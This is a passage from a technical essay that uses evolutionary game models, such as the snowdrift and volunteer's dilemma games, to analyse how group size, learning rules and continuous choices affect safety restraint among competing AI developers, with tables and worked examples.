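| Group size | Average benefit received | Average cost paid | Average payoff | Payoff if exactly one player always restrained |
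|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

When group size rises from two to five, the average player loses 0.11 in benefits because the road stays blocked more often, but saves 0.14 in costs because one job serves five people instead of two. The saving is larger, so the average payoff rises.

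For comparison, the last column shows that a group of five that could agree on who shovels would get 0.90. The gap between that and the actual payoff widens as groups grow. Weesie and Franzen note that players would rather commit in advance to a lottery among the whole group than leave the job to whoever volunteers.

If each restrainer bears all of c, the average payoff stays at b − c for every group size. A player could secure the same payoff by always restraining, so the players gain nothing on average from the presence of others who might restrain instead.

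When players differ, the average payoff can again rise with group size. *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2025) studies players who have different costs and know only their own. In this model too, the chance of success may fall as the group grows, but the average payoff never does. In very large groups, every player expects to do as well as someone with the lowest possible cost. If frontier developers differ widely in what a delay would cost them, this model may be more realistic.

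The pattern reverses when the job requires more than one restrainer and each bears a fixed cost that it cannot recover. Nöldeke and Peña found in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* that, in this case, both the average payoff and the chance of success fall as the group grows.

For a blocked road, the average payoff is a reasonable measure of how well a group is doing. It is a poor measure if failure means a catastrophe, because it includes only the players' payoffs. Suppose the good is a safety technique, and without it an accident harms many people outside the industry. Developers who ignore that harm when choosing their strategy will settle at the same mix as before. With r = 0.5, going from two developers to five raises the expected harm to everyone else from 11 to 22 per cent of the damage, while the developers earn slightly more.

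By contrast, a catastrophe that also hits the developers changes their own payoffs. The benefit b is the difference in one player's payoff between success and failure, so a worse failure means a larger b and a smaller r. The next table gives the chance that nobody restrains for several values of r, again with a shared cost.

| Cost-to-benefit ratio | 2 players | 5 players | 10 players | Very large group |
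|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 22% | 25% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 59% | 62% | 65% |

Higher stakes make failure much rarer at every group size, but they also make the failure rate more sensitive to group size. When the cost is a twentieth of the benefit, pairs fail about once in 1,500 games and groups of five about once in 185. That is an eightfold increase, compared with a twofold increase at r = 0.5. Most of the increase comes with the first few extra players, so going from two developers to five raises the failure rate far more than going from ten to a hundred.

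### Does the share always fall?

Peña and Nöldeke (2018), in *Group size effects in social evolution*, proved that the stable share of restrainers falls with group size in every game whose gains change sign once, from plus to minus, provided that the gains do not themselves depend on n. The proof rests on a relation between the average gains in groups of neighbouring sizes:

g_n(x) = g_(n+1)(x) − (x/n) g′_(n+1)(x),

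where g_n(x) is the average gain from restraining in groups of size n, and g′ is the slope of that gain as x increases. At the stable mix for groups of n + 1, the average gain is zero and the slope is negative, since otherwise the mix would not be stable. The right-hand side is then positive. At that same mix, restraining therefore still pays in a group with one player fewer, so the smaller group must settle at a higher share.

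At a tipping point the slope is positive, and by the same argument the tipping point also falls as groups grow. In the threshold games of Souza and colleagues, when a task takes three restrainers, with b = 4 and c = 2, going from groups of five to groups of ten lowers the tipping point from 21 to about 10 per cent and the stable mix from 83 to about 46 per cent. Restraint is therefore easier to start in the larger groups, but a smaller share of players ends up restraining.

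A larger group can also have no stable mix. Peña and Nöldeke give an example in which the task needs four restrainers, restraining lowers a player's payoff by 1, and success raises every player's payoff by 2.8. Groups of five have a tipping point at about 61 per cent restrainers and a stable mix at about 86 per cent. In groups of six, neither exists and racing always takes over. A restrainer makes a difference only if exactly three others restrain, and the chance of this must be at least about 36 per cent for restraint to break even. With four other players, the chance reaches 42 per cent at some mixes, but with five it never exceeds 35 per cent.

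All these examples keep the required number of restrainers fixed as the group grows. Peña and colleagues (2024) found that if the number of racers the group can tolerate stays fixed instead, the share of restrainers rises rather than falls with group size. Suppose success is worth 4, restraint costs 1, and the group succeeds only if at most one player races. The stable mix is then about 92 per cent restraint in groups of five and 96 per cent in groups of ten. As before, the population reaches the stable mix only if it starts above a tipping point.

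If one AI developer can solve the problem for everyone, it is safe to conclude that more competitors means less restraint. That conclusion is much less safe if two reckless developers are enough to cause a disaster, however many careful ones there are.

### When the stakes depend on group size

So far b and c have been the same for every group size. In practice, an extra player could change either. If each additional developer makes an accident more likely or more damaging, preventing accidents becomes more valuable and b grows with n. If developers instead compete for a fixed market that safety work keeps open, each gets a smaller share and b shrinks as n grows.

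A shrinking benefit reinforces the effect of group size. Peña and Nöldeke proved that the share of restrainers in the stable mix still falls with n if the gains get smaller as the group grows. For example, suppose a total benefit of 8 is divided equally among the players and the shared cost is 2. In pairs each player gets 4, and two thirds restrain. In groups of three each gets 2.67, and 23 per cent restrain. In groups of four restraint dies out, because each gets 2, which is no more than the cost to a lone restrainer.

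Tipping points follow no such general rule. In one of their threshold games, producing the benefit takes three restrainers, each restrainer bears a cost of 1, and the players split the benefit. When a fifth player joins a group of four, the tipping point falls from 31 to 29 per cent if the total benefit is 20, but rises from 40 to 42 per cent if the total is 14.

A benefit that grows with n, or a cost that falls, works against the effect of larger groups. How large the change must be depends on whether the aim is to keep the share of restrainers up or the chance of failure down. To keep two thirds of the players restraining, the benefit would have to be 12 times as large in groups of five as in pairs, and nearly 1,500 times as large in groups of ten. To keep the chance of failure at the 11 per cent of the two-player game, the benefit would have to be only 1.45 times as large in groups of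 five and 1.63 times in groups of ten, and 1.82 times is enough for groups of any size. If the benefit grows in proportion to n, the share of restrainers still falls, from 67 per cent in pairs to 46 per cent in groups of five and 32 per cent in groups of ten, but the chance of failure also falls, from 11 to 4.4 and then to 2.1 per cent.

A low share of restrainers therefore does not reliably indicate danger. If the stakes have grown with the size of the field, ten developers of whom three restrain may be safer than two developers that restrain two thirds of the time.

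Costs can also fall because restrainers help each other. With an equal split, two restrainers have the same total cost as one acting alone. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies (2025)*, the cost to each falls exponentially with the number of restrainers. If the benefit is 1 and the cost to a lone restrainer is 0.1, the cost to each is 0.01 with two restrainers and 0.001 with three. The share of restrainers still falls with group size, but the chance of failure drops from 0.012 per cent in pairs to 0.002 per cent in groups of five. This drop depends on a low initial cost. If the cost to a lone restrainer is 0.5, the chance of failure again rises with group size, from 11 to 20 per cent. Few tasks become so much less costly in total when a second party joins, so this looks more like a special case than a general solution.

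### Groups whose size fluctuates

The number of players may also vary from one game to the next. Fontanari and Santos based their model on casual groups, such as people chatting on a pavement. Individuals leave a group at a fixed rate and are then alone until they join another. Groups change much faster than players change their strategies, so each player experiences many group sizes before comparing its earnings with another player's.

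Fontanari and Santos found that when group size fluctuated, the share of restrainers was never lower than in groups fixed at the average size. When costs were low enough, racing disappeared, which can't happen in this game when groups have a fixed size of two or more.

The difference comes from the time players spend alone. A player on its own gets b − c by restraining and nothing by racing, so restraining is always better. Suppose each player spends a quarter of its games alone and the rest in groups of five, with b = 4 and c = 2. The gain from restraining is 2 in the solitary games, and in groups of five it averages no less than about −0.56, whatever the mix. Over all its games, a player therefore gains on average by restraining at every mix, and the racers die out. The average group size here is four, but if every group had four players, only a third of players would restrain.

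If each game has either one or two players, the stable share of players who restrain is the two-player share divided by the proportion of games played in pairs. With r = 0.5, the stable share is 83 per cent when players are alone in a fifth of their games, and everyone restrains once they are alone in a third.

Fontanari and Santos consider groups that attract newcomers in proportion to their size. They find that full restraint remains stable however large the average group becomes, provided the cost is below 6/π², or about 61 per cent, of the benefit. With groups of fixed size, the share of restrainers would fall to zero as that size increased.

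This result depends heavily on how the model assigns players to groups. Fontanari and Santos draw each player's group size from the list of groups, so a solitary player counts as much as a group of a thousand. They also worked out the alternative of picking a player at random, who is likely to belong to a large group because large groups contain more people. Under this alternative, the guarantee no longer holds. When the average group has about 145 members, full restraint is stable up to a cost of 61 per cent of the benefit under their method, but only up to about 14 per cent under the alternative. As groups grow further, the limit under the alternative falls to zero.

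The model also assumes that each player uses the same strategy alone and in a group, and this assumption matters more for companies. A developer that can see whether it has competitors could fix a problem when nobody else will, and wait when somebody else might. What it learned alone would then not affect its behaviour in a group, and restraint in groups of five would fall back to 26 per cent. Fluctuating group size therefore increases restraint only if players carry habits formed alone into competition.

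## Choosing the learning rule

In the stable mix, restraining and racing have the same average payoff. The calculations so far used the replicator equation to bring the population to this mix, but players who learn in other ways may settle elsewhere. In one large population, the mix stays stable under any rule that reliably moves players towards the action with the higher average payoff. Mistakes, lucky results and missing information can shift it. The outcome changes more when players know which role they have, because players in one role then tend to restrain while those in the other race.

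### Copying those who earn more

The replicator equation describes players who copy better earners with a probability proportional to the gap in payoffs. In Ramazi and Cao's (2019) *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games*, players compare the average payoffs they earn against the whole population. A player has to see what another player does and earns, but doesn't need to know the payoff table or how many others restrain. Earnings are harder for AI developers to observe, because a rival's delayed release is often public but the delay's effect on its earnings is not.

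Many models use a different copying probability. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, describe a rule in which a player copies another with probability

1/(1 + e^(−w(other's payoff − own payoff))).

This is the Fermi function, borrowed from physics, and w is the selection strength. At w = 0 the player tosses a coin. At w = 1 it copies someone who earns 1 more with a probability of 73 per cent, but also copies someone who earns 1 less with a probability of 27 per cent. When w is very large, it copies anyone who earns more, however small the gap. For a large population, their formulas lead to

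dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(w g(x)/2),

where g(x) is again the average gain from restraining. The function tanh always has the same sign as the number inside it, so the share of restrainers rises and falls exactly where it did before. Selection strength changes how fast the population reaches the stable mix, and leaves the mix itself alone.

That result requires players to compare average payoffs. Zheng and colleagues had their simulated players compare single games in 2008, and good and bad luck cancelled out because copying was proportional to the gap. With players who copy anyone who did better, luck no longer cancels. In the shared-cost game, a racer whose group cleared the road earns more than any restrainer, and a racer whose group got stuck earns less than any restrainer. The two flows balance when a racer gets stuck exactly half the time:

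(1 − x)^(n − 1) = 1/2.

The solution is 50 per cent restrainers in pairs, 16 per cent in groups of five and 7 per cent in groups of ten, compared with 67, 26 and 13 per cent under the replicator equation when the cost is half the benefit. This solution doesn't depend on the cost, so a cheap safety measure would spread no further than an expensive one, as long as both cost less than the benefit.

Imitation can even lead players away from the action that would give them a higher payoff. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) distinguishes outward-looking rules, under which players look at other players' payoffs, from inward-looking rules, under which they look at their own actual or possible payoffs. It considers games in which every racer out-earns every restrainer whenever both are present. If players in these games also occasionally choose an action at random, with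 both actions equally likely, outward-looking rules keep the average share of restrainers at or below one half. In the paper's public goods example, this happens even when restraining would raise a player's own payoff. Racers also out-earn restrainers in every mixed snowdrift group, so imitation and best response can favour different actions when the whole population is a single group.

### Responding to what others do

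Under best response, players revise one at a time, and each picks the action with the higher payoff against the current mix. A revising player restrains if g(x) is positive and races if it is negative, so the population again ends up at x*. Players must know the payoff table and know, or estimate well, the share of restrainers, but they don't need to see what payoffs anyone has received.

If everyone races, imitators have no restrainer to copy and keep racing, whereas the first best responder to revise starts restraining. In the five-driver game with b = 4 and c = 2, the population reaches the stable mix once 26 per cent of players have revised. If all players revised at once, however, they would all switch to restraint, then all back to racing, and so on without end. Developers could run into this problem if they set their plans in the same season and can't see each other's.

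Real players also misjudge. The usual way to model this is the logit rule, which *On the stability of the logit dynamics in population games* (2023) describes as the behaviour of agents who aim for the best action but sometimes choose a worse one. A player who revises restrains with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g(x)/η)), where η is the noise level. The population rests where

η ln(x/(1 − x)) = g(x).

As η shrinks to zero, the solution approaches x*, and as η grows, it approaches one half. For b = 4 and c = 2 with a shared cost, the equation gives these values:

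| Noise (η) | Restrain, pairs | Restrain, groups of 5 | Restrain, groups of 10 | Nobody restrains, pairs | Nobody restrains, groups of 5 | Nobody restrains, groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 26% | 13% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 28% | 15% | 12% | 19% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 35% | 28% | 16% | 11% | 4% |
| 1 | 57% | 40% | 39% | 18% | 8% | 1% |

At η = 0.5, a player picks the better action 88 per cent of the time when that action is worth 1 more than the other, or half the cost of clearing the road. That much noise lowers restraint in pairs and raises it in larger groups. It also reverses one of the main results about group size, that larger groups fail more often when players respond accurately. With this noise, groups of ten fail much less often than pairs, because one player who restrains by mistake is enough to clear the road and a group of ten is more likely to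 include one.

The protection that larger groups get under the logit rule may not extend to companies. The rule assumes that a player who sees no difference between the two actions restrains half the time. A company under commercial pressure may instead race whenever the case for restraint is unclear. Its mistakes would then lower the share of restrainers, even in larger groups.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

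Players who see neither other players' earnings nor the current mix of actions may still notice that they are doing badly. Under aspiration learning, a player compares its payoff with a level it hopes to reach, and is more likely to switch to the other action the further its payoff falls short. Du, Wu and colleagues (2014) analysed this rule for many-player games in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*. Their switching probability is the Fermi function with the aspiration level in place of the other player's payoff.

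For weak selection, when payoffs only slightly affect switching, they proved that restrainers outnumber racers on average if

C(n − 1, 0)/1 + C(n − 1, 1)/2 + … + C(n − 1, n − 1)/n < b/c.

The left side equals (2^n − 1)/n, so the benefit must be more than 6.2 times the cost in groups of five and 102.3 times in groups of ten. Du and colleagues also studied stronger selection numerically, using benefits of 1.5 and 15 in groups of five and ten. The population was 100, and the cost and aspiration level were both 1. Consistent with the condition, restrainers could be the majority only in groups of five with a benefit of 15.

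They compared this with the matching condition for imitation, which requires the benefit to be only 2.28 times the cost in groups of five and 2.93 times in groups of ten, and concluded that aspiration learning is less favourable to restraint in the snowdrift game. That contrast doesn't carry over to large populations. There, the stable mix has more than half restrainers exactly when g(1/2) is positive, which works out to the same condition as for aspiration learning. With a benefit of 15, a cost of 1 and groups of ten, the game meets the imitation condition, yet the replicator equation gives only 36 per cent restrainers. The imitation condition applies to finite populations under weak selection in which new behaviour is so rare that nearly everyone usually acts alike.

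The condition shows which action is more common, but not the exact share. In a large population, the share settles where equal numbers of restrainers and racers switch. If everyone earns far more than they aspire to, the share is the same as under the logit rule with noise 1/w. If everyone earns far less, they all keep switching and half of them restrain at any time. In the five-driver game with w = 1, about 41 per cent restrain when players aspire to a payoff of 1, and 46 per cent when they aspire to the full benefit of 4. Higher aspirations therefore produce more restraint here, but only because a dissatisfied racer has no alternative except restraint. A dissatisfied company could instead cut costs, change products or race harder.

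Reinforcement learners compare their own results for both actions. In the simple form of Q-learning that Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) examined in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, a player keeps a running score for each action and moves that score a little towards each new payoff. It usually picks the action with the higher score, and a number T, the exploration rate, sets how often it tries the other. They showed that the average course of such learning follows the replicator equation with an extra term. For one large population the equation is

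dx/dt = x(1 − x)[g(x) − T ln(x/(1 − x))].

*Sato-Crutchfield formulation for some Evolutionary Games*, the source of a one-population hawk-dove version, uses a term of the same form. The bracket is zero exactly at the rest points of the logit rule, with T in place of η, so the table above also applies to these learners. The derivation assumes that a player samples its actions and averages the payoffs before each update. This assumption suits software that plays thousands of rounds better than a company that releases a few major models a year.

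*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that two Q-learners who value past experience and future rewards can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where the replicator equation predicts none. The review also cites behavioural experiments in which imitation accounted for about 62 per cent of people's choices. Other experiments it cites found that people often respond to what others do and not to what others earn, which counts against payoff-based copying as a full account of human learning.

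Researchers have recently begun to put language-model agents into these games. In *NetworkGames* (2025), agents with assigned personalities restrained 52.8 per cent of the time in a two-player snowdrift game whose stable mix is one-third restraint. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so the average gives little sign that the agents responded to the payoffs, although their restraint rates varied widely. Two newer test suites use many-player games in which each volunteer pays the full cost. *Coopshift* (2026) uses three-player groups and four cost-to-benefit ratios from 0.125 to 0.875, for which the stable mix falls from 65 to 6 per cent volunteers. In *M3-BENCH* (2026), five agents play ten rounds with a benefit of 8 and a cost of 3. At the stable mix, each agent volunteers 22 per cent of the time, and nobody volunteers 29 per cent of the time. This suite also records whether agents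 settle into fixed roles, so it can distinguish a random mix from a division of labour.

### When players can tell their roles apart

So far every player has come from the same population, and nothing has marked one out from another. Now suppose that each game pairs a leader with a follower, drawn from two large populations. Let x be the share of leaders who restrain and y the share of followers who do. In the two-driver game, the replicator equations become

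dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(b − c) − y(b − c/2)]

dy/dt = y(1 − y)[(b − c) − x(b − c/2)].

In a single population, extra restraint makes restraint less worthwhile for the same players who have taken it up, and this feedback keeps the mix of restraint and racing stable. Using two populations removes the feedback, because each side's gain from restraining then depends only on the other side's behaviour.

The point where two thirds of each side restrain is still a rest point for b = 4 and c = 2. But suppose 70 per cent of leaders and 65 per cent of followers restrain. A leader then gains 0.05 by restraining, while a follower loses 0.1. Leaders restrain more and followers less, which widens the gap further. To see this for any small disturbance, let u and v be the deviations of x and y from x*. Near the rest point,

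du/dt = −Kv and dv/dt = −Ku,

where K = x*(1 − x*)(b − c/2), or 2/3 in the example. The sum u + v shrinks at rate K, but the difference u − v grows at the same rate. The population returns to the mix only if both sides start with exactly the same share. Otherwise, the side that starts with more restrainers ends up doing all the restraining.

Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, explain that this result doesn't depend on the replicator equation. Any rule under which the action with the higher payoff always spreads leads to specialised roles from almost every starting point if there are two populations, and to the mix if there is one. The number of populations therefore matters more than the choice among these rules.

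If leaders and followers have different costs, both below b, either side can take the restraining role, and the division of roles is stable once established. Starting conditions determine which side restrains, so the side with the higher cost can end up providing all the restraint.

Larger groups can specialise too. If five drivers have distinct roles and the driver in one role always shovels, that driver would lose 2 by stopping and each of the others would lose 1 by joining in. One player in five restrains, which is not far from the 26 per cent in the random mix, but the road is always clear, whereas in the random mix it is blocked 22 per cent of the time. An observer who counted only restrainers could easily mistake one case for the other.

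Noise can weaken specialisation. Two Q-learners who play each other repeatedly follow the two-population equations, since each adapts only to the other. Kianercy and Galstyan found that such pairs specialise when they explore little, and that above a critical exploration rate only one rest point remains. For b = 4 and c = 2, their formulas give a critical rate of about 0.73. At a rate of 0.5, one player restrains 96 per cent of the time and the other 15 per cent. Above the critical rate, both restrain a little under 60 per cent of the time. In the snowdrift example of *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025), a player does better being sensitive to payoffs when its opponent is insensitive, and vice versa.

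Poor information can have a similar effect. Arigapudi and colleagues studied players who see only a few opponents and choose the best reply to that sample. Near a specialised outcome, a player who meets a rare exception may treat it as typical. If the cost is slightly less than half the benefit, and on each side 60 per cent of players look at one opponent while the rest look at three, then by their condition specialised roles are unstable and both actions survive on both sides. If every player looks at the same number of opponents, and at least two, the population specialises again from almost any starting point.

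Players may also meet others in their own role. If players in both roles meet the other role in a share p of their games and their own role in the rest, the difference between leaders and followers grows only when p is above one half. In the example, specialisation is complete once p passes two thirds. At 60 per cent, either all the leaders and 17 per cent of the followers restrain, or all the followers and 17 per cent of the leaders do, depending on which side of the divide the populations start. The two-population model fits two frontier developers that mostly watch each other better than it fits a large group in which any developer may be the next rival.

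| Question to ask about the players | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can they see what others earn? | Imitation is possible | Use a rule based on others' actions or a player's own payoffs |
| Do they know the payoffs and how many others restrain? | Best response, with noise if they misjudge | Aspiration or reinforcement learning |
| Do they judge by averages over many games? | Luck largely cancels out | Model each comparison, since luck can move the share |
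| Do they race when the case for restraint is unclear? | Build in that default | The logit rule may do |
| Can they tell roles apart, and do they mostly meet the other role? | Use several populations and expect specialisation | Use one population and expect a mix |

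## When restraint is a matter of degree

So far every player has either restrained or raced, but many real choices are matters of degree. A driver can clear a third of the drift and get back in the car. An AI developer can delay a release by a week or a year, or spend 2 or 20 per cent of its computing power on safety. When players can choose any level, they may still divide into restrainers and racers, or they may all settle on the same intermediate level. A game with only two options cannot distinguish these outcomes.

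### The continuous snowdrift game

Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, asked how a population that starts out uniform could come to contain both types. In their continuous snowdrift game, each player chooses a contribution x, which here can be anything from 0 to 1. (In this section x is a contribution, not the share of restrainers.) The player's payoff is

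B(τ) − C(x),

where τ is the group's total contribution, B is the benefit that everyone gets from it, and C is the cost of the player's own contribution. A full racer contributes 0 and a full restrainer contributes 1. Unlike at the crossroads, what a player pays doesn't depend on how many others help.

They analysed the game with adaptive dynamics, a method that follows a behaviour as it changes in many small steps. Suppose everyone in groups of n contributes X, and one player tries a slightly different amount, y. The other n − 1 players in its group still contribute X, so it earns B((n − 1)X + y) − C(y). If this is less than the others earn, the new amount dies out. If it is more, the new amount spreads and, when the change is small enough, normally replaces the old one. The process then repeats with another small change.

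B′ is the added benefit from a small extra contribution, and C′ is its added cost. The common level X rises when B′(nX) is greater than C′(X), falls when it is smaller, and stops changing when the two are equal. Three conditions describe what happens at such a stopping point, using B″ and C″, the rates at which B′ and C′ change.

- **Selection stops at X** when B′(nX) = C′(X). A little more restraint then costs a player exactly what it gains.
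- **Selection leads to X** when nB″(nX) − C″(X) is negative. If everyone contributes slightly more, the total grows n times as fast as each contribution, which is where the n comes from. The negative sign means that contributing more pays below X and doesn't pay above it.
- **The population splits at X** when selection leads there but B″(nX) − C″(X) is positive. Only one player now deviates, so the n disappears. The positive sign means that X is the worst choice in its neighbourhood, and players who contribute either more or less than X do better. If the sign is negative, X is the best choice nearby and the population stays there.

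*On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* (Molina and Earn, 2021) gives the first and third conditions for groups of n, along with a correction for small populations. Differentiating the first condition with respect to X gives the second.

A population can therefore move steadily towards a level and then split into groups with different levels once it gets there, which is called evolutionary branching. This can happen because the second condition concerns a change by the whole population, while the third concerns a change by a single player.

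### A worked example

Take two players with

B = 6τ − 1.4τ² and C = 4.56x − 1.6x².

Both curves flatten, so each extra unit adds less benefit and less cost than the last. The slopes are B′ = 6 − 2.8τ and C′ = 4.56 − 3.2x. With τ = 2X, they are equal when 6 − 5.6X = 4.56 − 3.2X, so X = 0.6. Since B″ = −2.8 and C″ = −3.2, the second condition gives 2(−2.8) + 3.2 = −2.4 and the third gives −2.8 + 3.2 = 0.4, so the population should move to 0.6 and then split.

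When everyone contributes 0.6, each player earns 3.024. A player who switches to contributing y earns 0.2(y − 0.6)² more. This advantage is only 0.002 for a move to 0.5 or 0.7, so the split starts slowly. It is 0.072 for a move to 0 and 0.032 for a move to 1.

Once there are two groups, their contributions keep moving apart until they reach 0 and 1. In this example, a player's payoff as a function of its own contribution is a parabola that opens upwards. When the two groups earn the same, they are on opposite sides of the parabola's lowest point, so each can raise its payoff only by moving away from the other.

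That leaves an ordinary snowdrift game between full restrainers and full racers. The gain from restraining is 1.64 against a racer and −1.16 against a restrainer, so about 59 per cent restrain by the two-player formula. The average contribution barely changes, from 0.6 to 0.59, but the average payoff falls from 3.02 to 2.69. Everyone ends up worse off than before the split, though each step raised the payoff of the player who took it. Even the common level of 0.6 was too low for the group, since everyone would have earned 3.46 at a common level of 0.93.

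Doebeli and Hauert simulated this case with 10,000 players and small random changes in contributions. As calculated, the population moved to an intermediate level and then split into very high and very low contributors. They call this outcome the "Tragedy of the Commune" and suggest that among people it could lead to conflicts over fairness. Hauert's review chapter, *Evolutionary Dynamics*, uses the same numbers, and its formula for the resting level also gives 0.6. Its general stability test misprints B″ − C″ as 2B″ − C″, which would wrongly predict that this population does not split. Its version for quadratic curves is correct.

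### Similar mixes, different outcomes

Doebeli and Hauert also simulated four other pairs of curves. The table compares the outcomes when players can choose any level to the two-player formula's predictions when they can choose only 0 or 1.

| Benefit B | Cost C | 2B″ − C″ | B″ − C″ | Share who restrain, two options | Outcome in small steps, any level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6τ − 1.4τ² | 4.56x − 1.6x² | −2.4 | 0.4 | 59% | All move to 0.6, then split into 0 and 1 |
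| 7τ − 1.5τ² | 4.6x − x² | −4 | −1 | 63% | All move to 0.6 and stay |
| 3.4τ − 0.5τ² | 4x − 1.5x² | 1 | 2 | 40% | All end at 0 or all at 1, depending on the start |
| 7τ − 1.5τ² | 8x − x² | −4 | −1 | 0% | All fall to 0 |
| 7τ − 1.5τ² | 2x − x² | −4 | −1 | 100% | All rise to 1 |

When players have two options, the first three rows are snowdrift games, and the formula gives a stable mix for each. A uniform population reaches that mix in small steps only in the first. In the second, everyone restrains to the same degree. In the third, 0.6 is a tipping point, and contributions that start below it fall to zero.

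The third row also shows that the outcome can depend on the size of the steps. If nobody else contributes, a player who contributes 0.1 loses 0.05, but one who goes straight to 1 gains 0.4. If such jumps were possible, the population would move from universal racing to the mix with 40 per cent restrainers and stay there. Adaptive dynamics assumes that they don't happen. That seems reasonable for an enzyme that yeast cells produce in slightly varying amounts, but much less so for a company, whose board can approve a whole safety programme in one meeting.

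With quadratic curves, the higher contributors end up at the maximum after a split, but with other curves they need not. In an EvoLudo simulation with a different pair of flattening curves, contributions start high and fall until the population splits, and the higher contributors then settle below the maximum. If contributions start very low in the same game, they drop to zero and stay there. A modeller who fixes the restrainers' contribution in advance may therefore set it at a level that players would not choose.

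### When a division disappears

Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, started instead from an existing division into full restrainers and full racers. They found that this division often did not survive when players could adjust their contributions slightly.

In one of their simulations, 10,000 players had the benefit 7τ − 1.7τ² and the cost 4.6x − x². With only two options, this game has a stable mix in which half the players restrain. Here B″ − C″ is −1.4, so a player's payoff plotted against its own contribution now has a peak between the two groups instead of a trough. Players in either group therefore gain by moving their contributions towards the other group's. In the simulation, the two groups merged into one with contributions near 0.5.

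In the half-and-half mix, everyone earns 2.65. A player who contributes everything half the time and nothing otherwise also earns 2.65, since randomising between two options gives the average of their payoffs. But a player who always contributes one half earns 2.825. The two-option game allows the first kind of compromise but not the second, which destabilises the mix.

Sasaki and Okada found that merging occurs over a wider range of parameters than a lasting division does. This compares areas on a diagram of possible games and doesn't show how common each kind is in practice. A firmer result is that no division can last if each extra unit of restraint costs more than the one before and each extra unit of benefit is worth less. A player's payoff then has a single peak whatever the others do, so two different levels of restraint can't both be best.

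In the simulation just described, merging raises the average payoff from 2.65 to 3.25 and leaves the average contribution at one half. But Sasaki and Okada found other games in which the common level brings less restraint or a lower payoff than the mix. One can construct such a case with B = 4.9τ − τ² and C = x + x². When players can only restrain fully or not at all, 95 per cent restrain and the average payoff is 3.71. When they can choose any level, everyone contributes 0.65 and earns 3.61.

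In *Evolution of cooperation and costly incentives in the continuous snowdrift game*, Sasaki (2016) added rewards that players pay for collectively. He found that branching, which divides the population, could later help such rewards emerge and raise welfare, while merging did not.

### Larger and changing groups

With the curves of the worked example, the common level falls from 0.6 in pairs to 0.28 in groups of three and 0.13 in groups of five. Even the group's total falls, from 1.2 to 0.83 and then 0.67. Larger groups therefore show less restraint here, as they did with two options. B″ − C″ remains 0.4, so the population still begins to split when it reaches the common level.

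Varying the group size can stop the split. In *Consequences of fluctuating group size for the evolution of cooperation*, Brännström, Gross and colleagues (2010) repeated a branching simulation from the 2004 paper, but replaced the pairs with groups of one or three players, equally often. The average group size was still two, yet the population stayed at a single, intermediate level of cooperation.

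This result depends on whether the benefit comes from the group's average contribution or its total. It was derived for games that use the average. A player who is alone sets that average, so any deviation moves it a long way along the flattening benefit curve. Using the average in the worked example changes the third condition from 0.4 to about −0.53, and X becomes the best choice. The example uses the total, so the condition stays at 0.4 and the split goes ahead. Published safety research probably adds up to a total that everyone can use, while a shared reputation for care might depend more on the average.

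*Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) reports that the shape of the benefit curve also matters when players interact only with their neighbours. The outcome depends on whether benefits grow steadily, level off, or rise slowly at first and then quickly before levelling off.

### What a two-option model assumes

A model with only two options assumes that the population divides into restrainers and racers. Its stability test varies the number of each, but does not allow a racer to restrain a little or a restrainer to restrain slightly less. A finding that "59 per cent will restrain" therefore shows that the proportion is stable, given that there are two types. Whether there will be two types depends on how payoffs vary across intermediate levels of restraint, which the two-option model leaves out.

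Two types in the data don't settle that question either, because other mechanisms can produce them. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,591 Honduran villagers chose how much to contribute in fixed groups of five over ten rounds. Contributions split early into a high and a low path, and few players switched later. People gave more after others in their group had given more, and groups in which about 60 per cent of members started above the norm were very likely to finish high. In a snowdrift game, by contrast, high contributions by others make a player's own contribution less worthwhile, and high and low contributors coexist in the same groups. Telling the two mechanisms apart therefore requires looking at how players respond to each other.

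The earlier calculations still apply to choices with only two options, such as whether to sign an agreement. For the length of a delay or the size of a safety budget, the modeller first needs to know how the cost grows. Setting up a safety team may be expensive and later work cheaper, in which case the cost curve flattens and a lasting division between restrainers and racers could emerge. A delay may work the other way, if a developer loses few customers in the first month and many in the sixth. As long as extra delay also brings diminishing benefits, similar developers would then be expected to settle on similar delays, and the game would give no basis for sorting them into restrainers and racers.

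## Correcting for a small population

The calculations so far assume that small groups are drawn from a very large population, so one player's behaviour has almost no effect on what its average rival earns. If six developers make up the whole population, each one affects all the others, and the formula for the stable mix can be badly wrong. Restrainers raise the earnings of the rivals they are compared with when players choose whom to imitate, and chance can eliminate either strategy.

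### Six developers in one group

Suppose all six developers play the shared-cost game together, with b = 2 and c = 1. The group size n and the population size Z are then both 6.

| Restrainers | Each restrainer earns | Each racer earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.83 | – |

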